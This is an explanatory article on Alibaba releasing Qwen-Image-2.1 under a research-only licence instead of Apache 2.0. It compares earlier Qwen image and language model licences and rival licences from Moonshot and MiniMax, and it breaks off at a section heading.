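# The licence change on Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1: from Apache 2.0 to research use only

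## What Qwen-Image-2.1 is and what a licence on its weights decides

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an AI model that generates and edits images. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, published its weights on 20 September 2026 for research use only. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter the model on their own machine. Earlier Qwen image models with downloadable weights carried Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. Qwen-Image-2.1 instead carries the Qwen Research License, which requires businesses to obtain a separate commercial licence from Alibaba to use the model.

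Alibaba published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models, and on ModelScope, its own equivalent. The accompanying model card, the page that describes a model and states its licence, records the change of terms in one line, `license_name: qwen-research`. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, treated that line as the real news of the release. Four predecessors (Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512) keep their Apache 2.0 licences on Hugging Face. The restriction applies to the new model and to whatever people build from it.

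### The model

Qwen-Image-2.1 makes pictures from written descriptions and edits pictures that users supply, two jobs that the older downloadable models split between them. Qwen-Image-2.0 had already combined these jobs in a small model before September, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*.

Most of version 2.1's features are useful to people who make pictures for a living. It produces transparent images directly, so a designer can lay a chair or a logo over any other image. It accepts up to ten reference images at once and keeps the people and products in them recognisable. Users can circle or brush over the area they want to change, or supply a mask, instead of describing it in words. The model produces images at up to 2K resolution without a separate enlarging step, as TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation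 and editing* (2026) reported.

The visual component of Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters, or learned numbers. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Press coverage often gives 7 billion as the size of the whole model, but that figure leaves out two other parts the model needs. A text encoder, taken from Qwen's vision and language model Qwen3-VL, turns the user's request into numbers that guide each step, and the VAE converts the compressed result into pixels.

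The model's size determines who can run it. The sample code on Qwen's page for the Turbo version, a faster variant that followed in October, loads the weights in a 16-bit format. At two bytes per parameter, 7 billion parameters take about 14 gigabytes. An Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card sold to gamers since 2020, has 24 gigabytes. The text encoder and the VAE need memory too, but software can move each part out of the card's memory when it has finished its work. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that the new model produces an image on an RTX 3090 in less than 30 seconds. The first Qwen-Image was much larger, with 20 billion parameters and a 53.97-gigabyte download, according to Willison (2025) in *Qwen-Image*.

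Alibaba claims that Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0, a closed model, on Alibaba's own internal benchmarks.

A freelance designer or a small online shop can own all the hardware the model needs. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026) placed the model's features closer to production work than to experiment. The licence therefore stops many of the people with the most reason to want the model from using it in their work.

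### Having the file and having permission

A licence on a model's weights is a permission from the rights holder, with conditions attached, that sets what people who download the weights may do with them. Nothing in the file checks who is using it, so it runs equally well for a doctoral student and an advertising agency.

A missing licence does not mean that everything is allowed. Cornelißen covered two other Chinese releases alongside Qwen's. StepFun, an AI developer, had opened a Hugging Face page for its model Step 5 Preview and promised weights for October, but the page held neither weights nor a licence. Cornelißen thought nothing could yet be said, even provisionally, about running the model on one's own servers. China Telecom had published its model Xing4.0 with weights under Apache 2.0, so a company could put it into a product without asking permission. Qwen-Image-2.1 falls between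 the two, because its weights are available but its licence permits only some uses.

Lawyers dispute whether copyright protects model weights, since a training run produces the numbers and no person writes them. Alibaba's new terms are titled the Qwen Research License Agreement, and an agreement may bind its parties as a contract even where copyright is doubtful. The dispute probably matters little to most businesses, because a company that has to assure its clients or insurers that it holds the rights to its tools will not want to rely on an untested theory. A hobbyist may never read the licence, and Alibaba may never find out about a breach, so in practice the terms affect firms that are careful about licensing the most.

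### Open weights, open source, permissive and research licences

Writers on AI use several terms for releases of this kind, often loosely. Such a release is like a dress designer putting a sewing pattern on a website.

A model has open weights if anyone can download them. This does not mean that people may sell what they make with the model, which depends on the licence.

Open source allows more. Anyone may use, study, change and share the work for any purpose, including commerce. The dressmaker may sell the dresses at a market, redraw the sleeves and pass on the altered pattern. TechNode called Qwen-Image-2.1 "open-source", while gen-ai.news called it "open-weight". By this everyday definition, at least, only "open-weight" fits, because businesses may not use the model freely. The formal tests and the European Union's rules need to be examined separately.

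A permissive licence is an open-source licence with few conditions. Apache 2.0, one of the best known, allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, provided that anyone who passes the work on keeps the notices that came with it. The OSAI Index (2025), a European catalogue that rates how open AI models are, lists Apache 2.0 as "OSI-approved" in its entry for one of Qwen's language models. OSI is the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source.

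A research licence lets people study, modify and test a model, but requires them to get permission for business use. "Non-commercial" in such a licence may mean more than unpaid. In an earlier research licence for its language models, Alibaba Cloud, the company's cloud computing arm, defined the word by reference to research or evaluation. Read strictly, that definition would exclude a parent who uses the model to make a birthday card, even though the parent earns nothing from it.

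### Weights, code, images and hosted services

A licence on an AI model's weights covers the weights, but someone who makes a picture with the model usually deals with other things too, and each can have its own terms.

Weights need a program to load and run them. Qwen's page for the Turbo version gives instructions for Diffusers, a Hugging Face software library that runs many different image models. People also use ComfyUI, a program in which the user builds an image step by step from connected blocks. A licence to use either program gives no rights in the weights, so a business that has checked only its software's licence still doesn't know what the model's licence allows. However, one licence can cover both code and weights when they come from the same company. Alibaba Cloud's earlier research licence covered the trained weights, the documentation, and the code for running, training and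 fine-tuning the model, to the extent that Alibaba distributed them. The model's terms can therefore apply to code that Alibaba ships with it, but not to an independent program.

A licensor can restrict the use of a model to produce images even if it claims no ownership of those images. Qwen-Image-2.1's licence forbids commercial use of the model without separate permission. An agency without that permission would break the licence by running the model to make a poster for a paying client, whoever owns the poster. The client's position is harder to judge, since the client never accepted Alibaba's terms and may not know which model the agency used.

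A hosted API lets a customer's program send requests to a model running on a provider's servers. The customer sends a description and gets back a picture, without ever receiving the weights. The provider's service terms bind the customer, and these can differ from the licence on the weights. For example, NVIDIA, the American chip company, offers the older Qwen-Image as a trial service. Its *Qwen-Image* page describes the model as ready for commercial and non-commercial use, but the trial runs under NVIDIA's own API Trial Terms of Service. A customer who knows that the weights carry Apache 2.0 therefore still has to read NVIDIA's terms.

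The owner of a model may sell commercial use of it through a hosted API while licensing the downloadable weights for research only. Another company would need a commercial licence from Alibaba before selling access to Qwen-Image-2.1, because selling access is a commercial use.

### Derivatives and LoRAs

Few people use a model exactly as its developer published it. A derivative is a model made by altering another. One common way to make one is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Another is compression, which stores each of the model's numbers less precisely so that the model takes up less memory.

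Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models, published a compressed version of Qwen-Image-2.1. *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF* keeps the layers that compression degrades most at higher precision and shrinks the rest. Its page carries the same "qwen-research" tag as the original. The file holds only the visual component, so users have to download the text encoder and the VAE separately. Anyone who combines these downloads should check the terms on each.

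The licence tag on a derivative model can be wrong, because the person who uploads the model chooses the tag. In *Model license*, a Hugging Face user called Nekuromento pointed out that the developer group MadeAgents had built a model on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model under Qwen's non-commercial research licence, and published it under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. MadeAgents acknowledged the mistake and corrected it. A company that had relied on the wrong tag before the correction would have had a weak defence, because MadeAgents could not grant commercial rights it had never received. With Qwen-Image-2.1, the safe course is to trace a derivative back to the model it came from and read that model's licence.

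A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts a model to a style or a subject without replacing its weights, so it is no use without the model. Much of a model consists of large square tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. A LoRA leaves the table unchanged and stores two much smaller ones, for example one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of corrections, which the software adds to the original when it runs the model. The two smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many as the original.

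Hobbyists and small studios make many LoRAs because they are cheap to train and easy to share, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image Family* page lists them as part of the ecosystem around the Apache-licensed models. A research licence restricts their use even when their makers offer them on generous terms, because anyone who uses a LoRA must also load the underlying model and needs permission for that. A studio also can't reuse its old LoRAs on the new model. A LoRA has to match the dimensions of the weight matrices it modifies, and those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Image-2.1 differ from those of the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. The studio would have to retrain its LoRAs on Qwen-Image-2.1, and to do that for paid work it would need the commercial licence before it started.

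## Earlier Qwen image models and their Apache 2.0 terms, August 2025 to July 2026

Between August and December 2025, Alibaba published the weights of six image models, all under Apache 2.0. It launched two newer generations as online services only, in February and July 2026, and appears never to have released the weights of either.

### Six models in five months

The Qwen team started its image project in May 2025 and published Qwen-Image on 4 August, the date the model card gives for both the announcement and the weights (Qwen, 2025). This first model only made pictures from text. Willison wrote that day that an editing version existed but that the team had not yet released it. Qwen-Image-Edit followed two weeks later.

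Most of the later models were updates, with the year and month in their names. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 could combine several input pictures, such as a person and a product, and worked best with one to three. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 was better at keeping faces recognisable in group photographs. Qwen-Image-2512 updated the text-to-image model, mainly to make people look less artificial. It came fourth overall and first among open models in blind tests on Alibaba's own platform, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new open Qwen image model aims for more natural-looking results*. Qwen-Image-Layered instead split a picture into layers, so that a user could move or delete one object without disturbing the rest.

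| Model | Weights released | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 18 August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 22 September 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | 19 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 23 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

The full set of dates comes from a sample prompt that Alibaba Cloud published to show how well Qwen-Image-2512 draws lettering. The prompt describes a slide on the history of Qwen-Image and gives a date for each open-source release. The first three dates match the news list on Qwen's GitHub page.

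The licences in this section come from the model cards. The licence section on the cards of the three editing models reads "Qwen-Image is licensed under Apache 2.0", which names the original model instead of the editing model. Qwen seems to have copied the line from one card to the next, though the card for Qwen-Image-Layered names the right model. The licence probably still covers the editing models, because the line appears on each model's own page under the heading "License Agreement", and Cornelißen also found Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face for Qwen-Image-Edit.

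Qwen lists 20 billion parameters for both Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit, and Edit-2509 is no smaller. immers.cloud's *Qwen-Image-2512* page lists about 20.4 billion parameters for that model's visual component, 8.3 billion for its text encoder and 126 million for its VAE. In 16-bit format, the visual component alone takes about 41 gigabytes, far more than an RTX 3090 can hold. Hobbyists got round this by compressing the weights or loading them one layer at a time. DiffSynth-Studio, a tool that loads by layer, runs Qwen-Image in 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

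### What Apache 2.0 grants, clause by clause

The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, published Apache 2.0 as a software licence in January 2004. AI developers later adopted it for model weights.

Section 1 defines "you" as a person or a legal entity, and a legal entity includes every company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same owner. Owning half the shares is enough for control. If one subsidiary downloads Qwen-Image, the permission therefore covers the whole corporate group.

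**Section 2** is the copyright licence. It allows the user to copy the work, alter it, display or perform it in public, distribute it and sublicense it, which means giving others the same rights. The permission is worldwide, perpetual and free of charge. It covers use for any purpose, so a business can use the work without asking.

**Section 3** is the patent licence. A company with the right to copy a model could still infringe a patent by running it, because patents cover methods as well as copyright's protection of copies. When Qwen-Image launched, VentureBeat described its new technique for tracking where text and picture elements belong. If Alibaba held a patent on that technique, section 3 would let anyone use it by running or selling Qwen-Image. A competitor who built a new model around the technique would still need Alibaba's permission, because section 3 licenses patents only for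 the released work.

A user can lose this patent licence by claiming in a lawsuit that the model infringes a patent. If a camera maker that uses Qwen-Image sues a hosting company, alleging that Qwen-Image infringes one of the camera maker's patents, the camera maker loses its patent licence for Qwen-Image on the day it files the suit. It keeps its copyright licence. A counterclaim making the same allegation has the same effect. Because "you" includes the whole corporate group, a parent company's suit could also end its subsidiary's patent licence. Suing over an unrelated product does not affect the licence. The clause is meant to discourage people from using a shared work while suing others for using it.

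**Section 4** sets the conditions for passing the work on, altered or not:

- Recipients must get a copy of the licence.
- Files that the distributor has changed must carry a notice of the change.
- Existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices must stay in place.
- If the work came with a file called NOTICE, its attributions must travel with the new version.

None of this affects a designer who runs Qwen-Image at home and sells the pictures, because the designer does not distribute the weights. A developer who distributes an altered model may license the alterations under different terms, including paid ones.

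The remaining sections mostly protect the licensor. Section 5 puts contributions under the same licence unless the contributor states otherwise. Section 6 gives no right to use the licensor's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. Sections 7 and 8 exclude warranties and most liability, and section 9 lets distributors sell their own warranty or support at their own risk.

The lack of a warranty matters more for an image model than for most software. VentureBeat pointed out that Alibaba had not disclosed its training data and, unlike Adobe and OpenAI, did not promise to help customers sued for copyright infringement over generated pictures. Apache 2.0 covers only the user's position with Alibaba, so it offers no protection against a claim from a photographer who recognises her work in a generated advertisement.

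### Why a new licence leaves the old rights intact

Both the copyright licence and the patent licence are "irrevocable". Only the patent licence has an exception, for lawsuits. In some legal systems an owner can withdraw a free permission more easily than a paid one, and the word "irrevocable" is meant to prevent that. Alibaba therefore can't end a user's rights in Qwen-Image by changing its mind or editing the licence tag on a web page.

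Apache 2.0 permits distribution only under the conditions in section 4, so a company that removes the required notices and republishes the weights is distributing them without permission.

Each Apache licence also applies to a particular work, and the research licence on Qwen-Image-2.1's weights governs only that model. A studio that built a poster service on Qwen-Image-2512 in January 2026 kept the same rights in that model after 2.1 was released. Its Apache licence gave it no right to the improvements in 2.1, since Apache 2.0 gives no claim on a licensor's future work.

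Alibaba has no duty to keep hosting the old weights and could take them down. It could also offer the same files to new users on stricter terms. Neither step would achieve much, because anyone who already has a copy may republish it under Apache 2.0, and the people who download that copy get the same permission. A company might then have to prove which terms came with its copy, and a saved licence file with a date on it would help.

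### What people built on these terms

Other companies offered Qwen-Image as a service from the first day. Qwen's GitHub page lists WaveSpeedAI, which hosted the model, and LiblibAI, a Chinese platform for image models. ComfyUI supported it the next day. By 9 August, five days after the release, users could add a LoRA called MajicBeauty for realistic portraits. In November a research institute of China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, published a method that made Qwen-Image nearly three times as fast by reusing intermediate results.

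Some of these services charge by the image. fal's *Qwen-Image-Layered* page marks the model for commercial use and lists a price of $0.05 per image. Apache 2.0 does not require fal to share that money with Alibaba.

NVIDIA's *qwen-image-edit* is a container, a package with the model and the software needed to run it. NVIDIA's software agreement governs the container, and its Open Model License governs use of the model. NVIDIA lists Apache 2.0 as additional information.

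PixVerse, which sells AI video tools, includes a notice for Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 in its documentation. It credits Alibaba Cloud with the copyright and tells anyone who redistributes the project to keep the notice. This suggests that PixVerse thought the licence worth complying with in public, but it doesn't prove that the company has used Qwen-Image on a paying customer's video, because the wording covers models that PixVerse "integrates or references".

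Developers who altered the models left similar records. QuantFunc's *Nunchaku Qwen Image 2512* is a compressed version for faster generation. QuantFunc calls it a "modification" under section 4(b), the clause on marking changed files, and keeps the upstream licence and attributions. ApexArtist combined several add-ons for Edit-2511 into one file, *Apex Consistency LoRAs Merge*, and credited the Apache-licensed base model. Hugging Face has listed 48 adapters (a category that includes LoRAs) and 26 fine-tuned versions for Qwen-Image-Edit, and 79 adapters and 41 fine-tuned versions for Edit-2509. These counts exclude private work and anything published elsewhere.

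Alibaba also benefited from the community's work. When it released Edit-2511, the Qwen team said it had built some popular community LoRAs into the model, including one for lighting and one that shows a scene from a new angle. People outside the company had in effect tested which features users wanted, without being paid by Alibaba.

### Two generations without weights

Alibaba announced Qwen-Image-2.0 on 10 February 2026. The model has 7 billion parameters, about a third as many as its predecessor. Its smaller size appealed to people who had struggled to fit the older models on their graphics cards, but they could not download it and could use it only through an invitation-only API or a free demonstration in Alibaba's chat service.

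The Decoder reported that this surprised nobody on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. In a passage headed "Open weights are likely coming", it said that the weights of the first Qwen-Image had come out under Apache 2.0 about a month after launch, and that most users expected the same again. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, had given some support to that expectation by releasing GLM-Image in January under the MIT licence, which is also permissive.

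The forum was wrong about the precedent, however. Qwen released the first model's weights on launch day, according to its model card, and Willison gave the size of the download in a post that same day. The closest thing to a delay was the two-week wait for the editing version. A launch without weights was therefore already a break from what Alibaba had done in 2025, although the forum treated it as routine.

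Alibaba published papers instead of the weights. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao et al., 2026), released in May, described how the team had built the model. On the report's Hugging Face page, one reader asked whether the model would ever be open source. Another put the chance at 50/50, reasoning that a report was little evidence either way because Alibaba had recently published a report without weights for one language model and weights without a report for another.

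In June the team published *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), which describes a further round of training that used human preferences. The new version gained 78 Elo points over the base model in text-to-image comparisons, which means voters would prefer its picture about 61 times in 100. When someone asked whether the public would get the model or only the papers, a commenter replied, "Just the papers". It is unclear whether the commenter worked for Alibaba.

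Alibaba released Qwen-Image-3.0 on 21 July 2026, again without weights. *阿里千问发布Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, introduced it as the third generation of the series. At first customers needed an invitation to use the API, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布图像生成模型Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026) reported. Alibaba opened it to everyone on 4 August, exactly a year after giving away the first Qwen-Image, in a Pro and a Standard version, according to 新浪网's *Qwen-Image-3.0正式上线千问AI平台，榜单排名国内第一* (2026). QwenCloud sells access to the Pro version through its *Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro* (2026) page, which has a pricing section instead of the download offered for the older models.

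The evidence that Alibaba never released the weights is good for 2.0 but weaker for 3.0. In August 2026, the Hugging Face pages for both 2.0 papers still linked to no model, although such a link appears only if a model's card cites the paper. Cornelißen's September list of 2.1's Apache-licensed predecessors included neither 2.0 nor 3.0. The only other evidence for 3.0 is the launch coverage, which describes API access but no download. Without released weights, neither model had a weights licence to compare, and customers used both under Alibaba's service terms.

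Qwen-Image-2.1 seems to be much the same as the downloadable model people had been waiting for since February. Its visual component matches the size reported for 2.0, and both models use Qwen3-VL as their text encoder. Alibaba released the weights seven months after launching 2.0, but without the Apache licence that most users had expected.

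## How Alibaba licensed its language models and began to charge large users, 2023 to August 2026

Alibaba first restricted a Qwen image model to research use in September 2026, but it had done the same with a language model two years earlier. It has released its language models under at least five different licences since 2023.

| Licence | A model that carried it | What a business may do without asking Alibaba |
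|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Qianwen License (August 2023) | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Use it in products with up to 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen License (September 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B | Use it in products with up to 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen Research License (September 2024) | Qwen2.5-3B | Test it, but not use it commercially |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Use it commercially at any size |
| Qwen3.8-Max License (August 2026) | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Use it commercially, unless the business sells model access or a work assistant and has revenue above $50 million a year |

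### Free below 100 million users

Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023*, named after the Qwen models' Chinese name, has a release date of 3 August 2023. Alibaba still used it in 2024 for Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters.

A company could use the model commercially for free until its product or service passed 100 million monthly active users. It then had to request a licence, and had no right to use the model until Alibaba agreed. On a literal reading, the count includes everyone who uses the product, whether or not they use its AI features. A messaging app with 150 million users would need permission to add a translation feature that used the model, even if few people used that feature.

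Few companies have a product that large, so most businesses could treat the model as free. Unlike Apache 2.0, the agreement also forbade anyone to use the model or its output to improve another large language model, unless that model was built on Qwen. For example, a start-up would have broken the agreement if it had generated sample answers with Qwen and used them to train a language model not built on Qwen.

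The clause on lawsuits was also stricter than the one in Apache 2.0, under which a user who files a patent suit over the model loses only the patent licence. Under Alibaba's agreement, a user who sues anyone for infringement over the model or its output loses all rights to the model on the day of filing. For example, a novelist who runs Qwen at home would have to stop using it if she sued a company whose Qwen chatbot reproduced her book.

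Alibaba could end the agreement if a user broke any of its terms, and the user then had to delete the model. Users also had to defend Alibaba, at their own expense, against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Chinese law governed the agreement, and only the courts of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, could hear disputes. A small company outside China would probably drop a dispute rather than hire a lawyer in Hangzhou.

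### Three licences for one family

In September 2024 Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 language models under three licences. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, came under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024). This agreement repeats most of the 2023 text, including the threshold of 100 million monthly users, but relaxes the rule on training other models. Developers may train their own models on Qwen's output, but if they make such a model available to others, its documentation must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen".

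Qwen applied the research licence to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. It uploaded the licence file on 18 September 2024 (Qwen, 2024). The model's Hugging Face page carries the tag "qwen-research", which Qwen-Image-2.1 also received two years later. MadeAgents had used the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B to build the model that it mistakenly offered for commercial use.

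The other general-purpose models in the family, with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, used the Apache 2.0 licence. A developer could build a paid app on the 1.5-billion or 7-billion model without asking Alibaba, but needed permission to build one on the 3-billion model, between them in size. Alibaba may have expected makers of phones and other small devices to pay for a model of that size, though this is a guess.

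Alibaba used the research licence again in early 2025 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that interprets pictures as well as text. In *Licensing of Qwen2.5-VL*, a user called goodev pointed out that the model's Hugging Face page listed the research licence while the GitHub repository appeared to be under Apache 2.0, and asked whether Alibaba had intended this. Both pages could be right, because a company can license its code and its weights differently. But a developer who read only the GitHub page might have put the model into a commercial product by mistake. The GitHub page for Qwen's latest language models lists no licence and directs readers to the file released with the weights.

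### Apache 2.0 for most models, no weights for the strongest

Alibaba then used Apache 2.0 more widely, releasing every downloadable size of Qwen3 under it in April 2025. According to Willison's *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026, also under Apache 2.0, and its largest downloadable model has 397 billion parameters.

However, Alibaba offered its strongest language models, the Max line it started in January 2025, only through its API and chat app, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. As late as May 2026 it withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, and it also withheld those of Qwen-Image-2.0 and 3.0 that year. For most of this period, then, businesses could either use a new Qwen language model's weights freely or not get them at all.

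### Moonshot's terms for companies that resell Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, introduced a middle course with its language model Kimi K3. It launched the model on its own platform on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet.

In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) compared the Kimi K3 licence with that of Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released a year earlier. Kimi K2 came under the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently, but its owner did not have to pay Moonshot.

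The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps that condition, with the new model's name, and adds one for companies that sell access to language models. Moonshot calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving outsiders access to a model, for example through an API, in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control" over its inputs, settings or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially if it or any of its affiliates runs such a business and their combined revenue passes $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

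The $20 million includes revenue from every source, not just from Kimi K3. For example, a retail group with $500 million in sales might own a small subsidiary that hosts other companies' AI models. The group would need an agreement before it put Kimi K3 into a shopping assistant for its customers, even if the subsidiary had never hosted Kimi K3.

Moonshot exempts internal use, such as a company's staff summarising their own documents, and anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's official products or certified partners. A tax program that uses Kimi K3 only to answer questions about tax forms does not count as a model service, because its customers get one feature rather than general access to the model.

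Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called the $20 million threshold "comically low", on the grounds that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison found that seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and that most charged the same prices as Moonshot. Those matching its prices may have signed agreements that left them little room to undercut it, but matching prices are weak evidence of this, and some of the seven may have been too small to need an agreement.

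In August, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Alibaba was planning similar revenue sharing. The licence Alibaba published that month is consistent with the report because it requires large resellers to negotiate with Alibaba, though Alibaba could ask them for a flat fee instead of a share of revenue.

### The Qwen3.8-Max License

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and said it would release the weights. Willison passed on a theory from the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a recent speech by China's president, Xi Jinping, in favour of open source might have influenced this change of policy.

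Press accounts disagree about when Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba launched the model on 2 August and released its weights, along with those of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, within a week. The news list on Qwen's GitHub page gives 12 August for the Max weights and 14 August for the 27B model. *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* (van Weelie, 2026) gives the same dates, so they are probably right.

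The downloadable Max model is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B because it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time. On its model card, Qwen describes it as the first Max-class model to be released openly. It handles only text, while the version Alibaba sells through its API also accepts images and can take in much longer documents by default.

Accounts of the licences conflict too. In the Qwen3.8 series, only the 27B model, which Alibaba released on the evening of 14 August, is open source under Apache 2.0. Van Weelie confirmed Apache 2.0 in that model's licence file and noted that the Max model had a custom licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) drew the same distinction, but TMTPost's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*, a Chinese news report of 14 August, described the whole series as open source under Apache 2.0.

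The Max licence closely resembles Moonshot's. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares it to the MIT licence, with an added requirement to credit the model in products that have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot's licence uses the same two thresholds and requires such products to show the model's name on screen. Alibaba's requirement probably works in much the same way.

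A business needs a separate licence from Alibaba if it meets both of these conditions:

- It runs a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant".
- Its total revenue exceeds $50 million over any 12 months in a row.

As with Kimi K3, internal use is exempt. According to eWeek, the licence also exempts certain single-purpose tools and AI tools unrelated to productivity. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reported no explicit geographic restrictions, although some users had speculated that Alibaba would exclude particular countries.

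Forkast described a model service as one in which the provider controls the inputs, but in Moonshot's licence the customer controls them. Moonshot's version makes more sense, because a customer who can send the model any request has general access to it. Since the two licences have so much else in common, Forkast may well have reversed the wording.

Alibaba's threshold is two and a half times Moonshot's, but it applies to more kinds of business. Suppose a company with $60 million in revenue sells a coding assistant that works only inside its own program. Moonshot would probably treat this as an ordinary product with a model built in and require no agreement, but Alibaba would probably treat it as a work assistant and require a separate licence. Alibaba sells its own work assistant, QwenWork, and API access to its models, so both parts of the rule apply to its competitors.

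eWeek predicted that any truly successful company would eventually have to pay Alibaba. By its own account of the terms, that is too strong. A bank with billions in revenue could use the Max model to sort its internal paperwork without a separate licence. A developer could also stay with the 27B model, which is free to use commercially however large the business becomes.

### A revenue threshold and a ban on commercial use

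The research licence on Qwen-Image-2.1 affects far more businesses than the Max licence does. An advertising studio with $1 million in annual revenue may use Qwen3.8-Max to write copy for its clients without a separate licence, because its revenue is below the $50 million threshold. But it needs a commercial licence from Alibaba to make the accompanying pictures with Qwen-Image-2.1, even for a single $50 job, because the research licence has no revenue threshold.

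The hardware requirements make this more awkward for the studio. Qwen-Image-2.1 runs on a single card that the studio may already own, while the Max model's weights take up about 4.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, equal to the combined memory of 200 RTX 3090 cards. The studio would have to pay a hosting company for access to the Max model, and a host with more than $50 million in revenue would need its own licence from Alibaba.

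Small businesses also have a good free alternative among the language models, the 27B model, which accepts text, images and video. A compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card. The model scored 52 on a broad index of AI ability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the Max model, which is nearly 90 times its size. Willison called the 27B model excellent but said it spends far too long thinking by default. Alibaba's image models include no comparable current alternative, so a business that wants one under Apache 2.0 has to go back to Qwen-Image-2512, from December 2025.

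### MiniMax's non-commercial licence

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also required permission for all commercial use when it released its downloadable language model M2.7 in 2026. The licence is based on the wording of the MIT licence but limited to non-commercial purposes (MiniMax, 2026). A business must get written authorisation from MiniMax before using the model commercially, and then display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on its website, in its product or in the documentation.

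MiniMax defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This includes charging for a product that relies on the model, using the model through an API to support a business, and deploying a fine-tuned version for a commercial purpose. A separate list of prohibited uses applies to everyone and includes any military purpose.

MiniMax's licence for M2.7 is clearer for private individuals than the research licence Alibaba wrote for its language models, which leaves ordinary private use in doubt. MiniMax expressly allows free personal use, and its examples include running the model on one's own machine to write code or develop applications.

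Freelancers are harder to classify. A programmer who runs M2.7 at home to write code for a paying client is doing something that MiniMax lists under personal use. The programmer could argue that the client is paying for the code and never uses the model, so no one is paying for M2.7. MiniMax could reply that the whole purpose of the work was to earn a fee, and it has the stronger case under its definition of commercial use.

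## What the Qwen Research License permits and forbids

The licence on Qwen-Image-2.1 lets people use, copy, modify and share the model for non-commercial purposes, and requires a separate licence for commercial use. How it affects a particular user depends mainly on what "non-commercial" means and whether this restriction covers images made with the model as well as the model itself.

### The 2.1 licence and its two predecessors

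Cornelißen quotes the central terms of the 2.1 licence, which are in section 2. Alibaba had already written two research licences for its language models, and these are the best guide to how the other sections are likely to work:

- The 2023 licence is Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), released on 30 November of that year.
- The 2024 licence came with the language model Qwen2.5-3B. The account that edited the file, jklj077, in *Update LICENSE*, left a record of the change that includes the clauses on ownership, lawsuits, governing law and unlisted uses.

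The 2023 and 2024 licences match almost word for word on those four subjects, so the 2.1 licence probably keeps much of the same wording. But Alibaba rewrote part of section 2, so a business should check any clause it relies on against the file published with the model.

Under the 2023 licence, a person accepts the terms by clicking to agree, or by using or distributing any part of the model. The agreement therefore applies even to someone who copies the weights from a colleague's disk and never sees a licence page. That person could argue that nobody can agree to unseen terms, but would gain little, because only the agreement permits them to use the model.

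### "Non-commercial" means research or evaluation

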